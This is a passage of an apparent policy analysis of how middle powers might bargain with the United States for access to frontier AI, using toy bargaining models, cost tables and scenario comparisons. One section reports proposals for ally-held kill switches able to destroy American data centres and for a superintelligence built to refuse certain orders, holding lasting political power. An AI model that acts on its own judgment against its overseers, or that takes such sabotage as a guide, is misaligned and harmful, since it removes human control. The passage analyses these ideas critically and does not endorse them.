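A better contract would let the host keep running the current model for a fixed period, perhaps a year, after any cut-off. The host would need a copy of the weights, which American officials might refuse to allow. Junior members can also host computing for each other. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two governments commit to exploring commercial hosting of national computing and public services. Such hosting would not give either government control over American chips or models, but Washington would find it harder to shut down the data centre buildings.

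### Bargaining as a group

Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* recommends small alliances, such as one between India, France and Japan, that could threaten to switch to open-weight models and other chip designs. Such an alliance gives A more to lose, but each member gives up some freedom to make its own deal.

A can try to break up the group. Take the earlier case in which B's contribution is worth 0.16 to A, C's 0.12 and D's 0.08. If all three would withdraw together, A accepts a common policy of up to 0.6. If C leaves the group, A risks losing only 0.24 and will accept at most 0.49. Suppose the policy settles at A's limit each time. A then gains 0.12 from C's departure and C loses about 0.10, assuming C wants the same policy as B. A can pay C 0.11 to leave and both will be better off, while B and D lose about 0.10 each.

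A deposit would prevent this deal if C forfeited more than about 0.02 by leaving. Leicht suggests that members of a joint project similarly commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in a form that a defector could not take back. He worries that the United States would offer a close ally such as Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. Washington might also try penalties. Brookings points out that the draft State Department letter of August 2026 objected to "duplicative initiatives" without naming China, so officials could apply that objection to a group of allies.

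### Resetting shares at fixed dates

A review clause requires members to recalculate shares, votes or rights of access at set times. It makes them bargain again with whatever S and V they have by then, but doesn't change S, V or K directly. It therefore helps the junior members only if they expect to be stronger by then or can settle the formula in advance.

Brookings proposes that access to shared computing and models should depend on continued contributions. This discourages free-riding, but it could speed up drift in a bloc whose leader is growing faster than the other members. If the leader, A, doubles its resources from 60 to 120 while the others' combined total stays at 40, A's share rises from 60 to 75 percent. If a review then resets votes in proportion to resources, and decisions need 67 percent, A goes from being able to block any decision to being able to pass any decision alone.

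Intelsat's yearly resets had the opposite effect because they were based on use, and other countries' use was growing. An AI bloc could instead let A's voting share fall but never rise. A would then have less reason to contribute more, or would want something else in return.

The clause should also specify what happens if a review fails. If the old terms continue, members who prefer them will stall. The member that can best manage without the agreement will have the advantage if it lapses. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the leader's advantage will keep growing once AI has automated most AI research. If that is right, a first review after one year would be much better for the junior members than one after five years.

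### Building a separate frontier project

Leicht's plan is the most ambitious way to improve the outside option. The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation, but he thinks they are too close to the United States to be reliable members now. The project would also offer cooperation to countries such as Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access one level below that of members, without full voting rights.

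A company with a small, powerful leadership would build the models. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the company and keep politicians from interfering in its technical work. Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, mostly from taxpayers.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Data centres with about 3 million advanced chips | $275bn–300bn |
| Subsidies and payments to keep public support | $80bn |
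| About 3,150 staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65bn |
| Existing AI companies and teams | $25bn |
| Rented and requisitioned computing until the data centres are ready | $25bn |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13bn |
| Foreign AI agents to help write code | $3bn |
| Total | $486bn–511bn |

Leicht says the computing figures could be well off and claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

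The project would need American chips, and Washington could stop their sale. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would respond to a block by withholding lithography machines, raw materials and, if the East Asian members have joined, memory. Nvidia depends on those supplies, so it would have a reason to lobby for the sales to continue. Leicht calls this a highly risky bet because the coalition would use its best leverage to protect the project and could no longer use it to secure access to American models. He hopes for a frontier model about two years after launch. Until then, the members would have spent heavily and would be almost as dependent as before.

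Leicht also argues against a cheaper project that stays a few months behind the frontier. He says that if the United States restricts access to the best models, second-best ones will not protect anyone, and if it doesn't, importing is cheaper. This seems too strong. In the earlier example, a free open-weight model cut what B would pay for access by about three-quarters, even though it was clearly worse. A weaker model can therefore improve the terms of access without replacing the frontier one. Leicht partly concedes this when he says that Chinese open models reduce American leverage a bit.

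Other proposals avoid the race Leicht describes. Forethought doesn't recommend that the allies develop frontier AI, because catching up would be very hard. ECFR's *Capability club* suggests sharing the cost of less conventional research that might reach the frontier by another route, which Leicht thinks is unlikely to work. Brookings would focus on AI for factories, hospitals and infrastructure, though it thinks even this would cost several hundred billion dollars. Leicht expects governments to reject his plan and, for now, prefers access deals and managed dependence.

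### Which safeguard suits which future

Winter-Levy and his coauthors at Carnegie combine the speed of progress and the frontier premium into four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large, because laboratories stop rivals from copying their models and Chinese systems fall further behind. They recommend finding a position in the supply chain that would make a cut-off harmful to whoever imposed it, which they think would help in almost every future and most of all in the dangerous ones.

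The best safeguards for each combination are less clear. The table gives our assessment, not Carnegie's.

| Progress | Gap | Likely to help most | Likely to help least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Chips for access | Switching to an open-weight model |
| Slow | Large | A separate project, which has time to catch up | Switching to an open-weight model |
| Fast | Small | Allied computing that can run each new open model | A separate project, which soon has cheap rivals |
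| Slow | Small | Ordinary purchases from several suppliers | A separate project |

Forethought's China option fits poorly with Chokepoint World. If Chinese systems are far behind, an ally that switches gets a poor substitute, so its outside option barely improves. The threat to switch could still worry Washington because Dutch machines or Korean memory might help China catch up. The threat would work by increasing the harm to A, and carrying it out would hurt both sides.

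### What governments have tried

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), September's call for mandatory testing, lists signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. (Stanciuc counted 21 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) The call also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and suggests that the proposed international body could convene states when AI reaches dangerous capabilities.

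The statement does very little to guard against drift, because it doesn't offer the United States anything or threaten to withhold anything. The Netherlands signed, but Taiwan, South Korea and Japan did not, so the group had little control over chips or memory. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls it "just a call to action" but sees it as a possible start to better coordination. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that leaders from 31 countries took part in a follow-up meeting in October and agreed that experts would discuss possible international mechanisms.

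The Paris declaration of November bypassed the American government by including American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, along with Canada, France and several other governments. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to some independent testing and early warnings. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Anthropic's promise may also be worth little to an ally if an American order forbids the company to keep it.

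Investment could do more to improve the outside option, but the sums are small. Global News reports that Canada will put $1.6 billion into Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Finland and Estonia asked the EU to invest in European frontier models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. But Brookings reports that the EU's planned public money for large AI data centres has fallen from €20 billion to at most €10 billion in 18 months, and that the first centres are unlikely to open before mid-2028.

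In early December 2026, eight European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mistral and Siemens, pledged to work together on AI. Mistral and ASML will develop European computing capacity, and 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion (Hürriyet Daily News (2026)). The Commission is also preparing a fund that could buy shares in AI and chip companies. The 30 projects, the Canadian investment and the data centres would together come to about $40 billion, even if the data centres attract all the private money the EU hopes for. That is 8 percent of Leicht's budget, and much of it will pay for things other than frontier models.

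### Binding the leader without driving it away

Forethought's two strongest safeguards are for a time when the United States might no longer need its allies' chips. One, which it credits to the AI Futures Project, is to give the allies kill switches that could destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access to its AI. The other is to build superintelligence so that it refuses to help the United States crush the middle powers.

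A safeguard like this can be so strong that A refuses to join. Suppose an agreement covers two periods that matter equally to A. V is 0.36 in the first but only 0.01 in the second, because A has by then built its own chip plants. Without a safeguard, A will accept a policy of 0.5 in the first period, gaining 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, and then push the policy down to 0.1 or below. A kill switch with K = 0.24 would be just enough to hold A to 0.5 in both periods. But A would then lose 0.24 in the second period, more than it gained in the first, so it would do better not to sign.

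A would accept at most about 0.43 for both periods. B should accept that if it has no better alternative, because its total loss would be about 0.65, compared with 1.06 if it got 0.5 in the first period and 0.1 in the second. The junior members may therefore have to accept worse terms at first to get terms that last. If the second period mattered ten times as much to A as the first, which is possible if A expected superintelligence to make its lead permanent, A would accept only about 0.20.

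Forethought gives an optimistic reason why the United States might agree. The country could still become very rich and protect itself, and would give up only the ability to dominate countries it doesn't want to conquer anyway. In return, those countries would cooperate and leave its data centres alone. But Forethought sees a serious problem with binding a superintelligence. The restriction would have to survive retraining, new laws, a more powerful model and an American attack on the computers running it. The United States would have to hand permanent political and military power to an AI, and its allies would have to verify that no group of people or machines could take that power back, which they could not establish by inspecting the training run.

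A hostile hacker might get control of a kill switch, or an ally might use the threat of one in an unrelated dispute. Requiring several allies to trigger it together would reduce both dangers, but it would also make the switch less useful to an ally that Washington had singled out.

The current administration opposes even international work on AI frameworks, so it seems very unlikely to accept either safeguard. The junior members can improve their outside options without American consent, so that is the more practical place to start. The United States could still retaliate. Brookings expects that it might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. A contract for access falls somewhere in between, because it needs American agreement but leaves the United States free to set its own domestic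 policy.

### A bloc without the United States

Removing the United States would leave the EU as the largest contributor. If Leicht's three core members paid roughly in proportion to their economies, the EU might provide 80 percent of the money, Canada 12 and Australia 8. If votes were divided the same way, the EU would win every vote alone under a simple majority or a two-thirds rule. It would be more dominant than A, which has 60 percent.

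Brookings wants major decisions to require a supermajority so that no member can dominate them or block one alone. With a two-thirds threshold, preventing the EU from doing either would mean keeping its share of the votes below about a third. Canada and Australia could then outvote the EU even though it would pay four-fifths of the bill, and European taxpayers might well refuse that arrangement. The United States presents the same difficulty in a larger bloc.

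The EU's member states might vote separately. No country would then have a majority, but the project could suffer from the rivalries over sites and national champions that Brookings describes. The Netherlands could also have more influence than its payments would give it, since the coercion shield relies on ASML. Leicht would spread the company across several cities to reduce the risk of depending on one country's laws. We would still need to ask who holds the weights, whose courts can give the company orders, and who can cut off the countries that pay for access but have no votes.

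### Two junior members choose

The Netherlands has a chokepoint and Britain does not. Suppose the United States sets terms of access separately for each, on a scale where 0 is what Washington would choose and 1 is what the ally wants. The numbers are invented.

| | Netherlands | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the bloc (S) | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Value of its contribution (V) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Terms both sides accept | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

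The Netherlands should first try to trade cooperation on chipmaking equipment for guaranteed access, before Congress passes the MATCH Act. If the United States can control Dutch machines without Dutch consent, that consent is worth less. A fall in V from 0.36 to 0.25 would cut the best terms available from 0.6 to 0.5. The Dutch government has so far concentrated on fighting the bill. In September the prime minister said he was confident of a workable agreement (Bloomberg, *Dutch Premier Hopes to Prevent More US Export Curbs on ASML*, 2026), but in November *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) still warned of renewed pressure on ASML.

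IO+ reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales at risk and that China might retaliate by restricting raw materials, so a version negotiated as part of the exchange should cover less equipment. The Netherlands also needs enough computing capacity to run open-weight models for the several months before a halt to lithography supplies would start to hurt.

Britain could start by improving its outside option, but that might end the arrangement. If it built enough computing to reduce S from 0.81 to 0.49, it would refuse any terms below 0.3, while the United States would refuse any above 0.2, so no terms would satisfy both. Britain would leave with 0.32 more than its old outside option, whereas staying would have gained it at most 0.17. Leaving would be worthwhile only if the computing cost it less than 0.15.

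Raising V first would be safer. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists specialising in one part of the supply chain as one of four strategies, and Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* similarly recommends finding a bottleneck between AI progress and its effects in the real world. Britain's best candidate may be safety testing, since its AI Security Institute already tests American models. If American companies came to rely on those tests and V rose to 0.16, the United States would accept terms of up to 0.4. Britain could then build the computing and still reach an agreement between 0.3 and 0.4. However, the institute can test only the models it has access to, and Washington could withhold those too.

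Cheaper models may meet many of Britain's needs in the meantime. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that near-frontier models are good enough for most uses in industry and healthcare if organisations deploy them at scale. Using such models would reduce Britain's dependence at much lower cost than a frontier project, though it would help less with cyber defence, where having the best model may matter a lot.

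Britain would also gain from bargaining jointly with the Netherlands, but the Dutch would want something in return. Suppose the United States had to give both countries the same terms or lose both contributions, worth 0.40 together. It would then have to make each concession twice and would accept at most about 0.45. If each country would otherwise get the best terms in its range, Britain would gain about 0.33 and the Netherlands would lose about 0.15. Britain would have to make up at least that loss, perhaps by sharing its test results, hosting Dutch computing or paying for part of a joint reserve of chips.
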